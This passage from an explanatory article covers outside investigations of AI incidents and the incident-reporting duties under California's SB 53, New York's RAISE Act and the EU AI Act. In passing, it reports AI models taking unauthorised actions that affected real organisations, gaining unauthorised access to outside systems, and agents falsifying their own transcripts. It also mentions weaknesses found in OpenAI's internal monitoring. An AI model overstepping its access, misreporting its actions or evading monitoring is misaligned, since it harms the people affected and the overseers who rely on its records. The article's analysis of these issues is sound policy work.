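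Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and say they could disclose any important removal by OpenAI. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators influenced some of their drafting choices. Less than a month before their report, METR published a list of questions that such an investigation should answer. The Decoder reports that the list included whether particular training runs had caused the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. OpenAI's terms left out the fixes and the earlier training incidents.

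A company that sets these terms gets credit for openness while keeping the most awkward questions out of the report. In aviation, by contrast, US accident investigators can take the flight recorder without the airline's permission. OpenAI had no obligation to invite outsiders in, but it did so while its own inquiry was still running, and it shared more data when they asked. Other companies may be less willing, especially after a more embarrassing incident. In September, a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (Painter, 2026) offered lawmakers factual information about what evaluators had observed. Painter is METR's president, so on this incident Congress was hearing from an organisation that had depended on OpenAI for access.

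An outside tester that keeps its own records is in a stronger position. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing Claude Mythos 5 when the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The institute published a report on August 4, and Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), in October. Because the institute had run the tests, it knew what had happened without asking Anthropic for transcripts. It still needed Anthropic's cooperation beforehand, because it was testing a version without the usual safeguards against hacking.

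### What companies must report

Three laws require, or will soon require, developers of the most powerful models to tell the authorities about serious incidents. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which is more than all but the largest training runs. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to the weights, and this leads to death or injury
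- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

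New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and legislators then amended it to resemble California's law. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident more broadly, as an event that leads, directly or indirectly, to a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment. The code of practice adds specific deadlines for the companies that signed it.

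| Law | In force | Deadline for the first report | Protection for trade secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Since January 2026 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Incident reports are exempt from public records requests; developers may redact the safety documents they publish |
| RAISE Act (New York) | From January 2027 | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | Developers may redact the safety documents they publish |
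| AI Act (EU) | Since August 2025; enforceable since August 2026 | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential |

These laws mostly let officials see trade secrets and restrict what the public sees. A Californian developer that redacts a published safety document must describe the redaction, explain it as far as possible, and keep the original for five years. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish an anonymised annual summary of the incidents reported to it. The EU's AI Act goes further by letting officials demand access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means.

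Employees can also report information that companies keep secret. SB 53 protects some staff who report catastrophic dangers, and the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report a suspected violation of law. An engineer at an AI company who suspected a violation could therefore show an official evidence that METR would have to redact.

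### Whether these duties depend on seeing use

Under SB 53, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers an incident, so a company that searches less carefully can have longer to report. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows how much discovery can depend on the search. In July the company scanned about 141,000 transcripts and disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, it noticed a set that its first search had missed, which led it to a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

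SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a procedure for identifying incidents, but sets no minimum for how much they must record or search. Developers can't report incidents that their monitoring misses. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had tested OpenAI's internal monitoring for three weeks and found several new weaknesses. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production systems, but METR has not verified this.

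The Californian definitions rely only partly on watching customers. Two of the four categories concern control of the weights and of the model, which a developer can investigate on its own systems. The other two set such a high threshold that ordinary misuse rarely qualifies. The extortion of 17 organisations with Claude Code would probably not have counted, because it fell far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would probably not have counted either, although eight people died and OpenAI had flagged the killer's conversations. The EU definition could cover a similar death in Europe if the model had contributed to it, and the provider would need the conversations to judge whether it had.

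It is arguable whether the Hugging Face break-in was a reportable incident in California. Nobody was injured, so it could qualify only under the deception category. It seems to fit that category because agents had falsified some of their transcripts during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. But OpenAI could reply that the falsification did not show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state would need the transcripts to judge that argument, and METR's published report contains only extracts.

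Developers are least likely to report incidents when they have the fewest records of how their models were used. Under zero data retention, a developer may be unable to confirm that its model played any part in a crime. When a cloud company resells a model, that company holds the logs, but SB 53 requires the developer that trained the model to report incidents. The developer of an open-weight model has the same duty but no record of use. The EU code partly accounts for this, since its signatories agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, research and complaints as well as in their own data. California also lets members of the public report incidents to the state. But a detective who finds an AI-written plan on a suspect's computer may have no reason to identify the model, and the developer would never learn that it had something to report.
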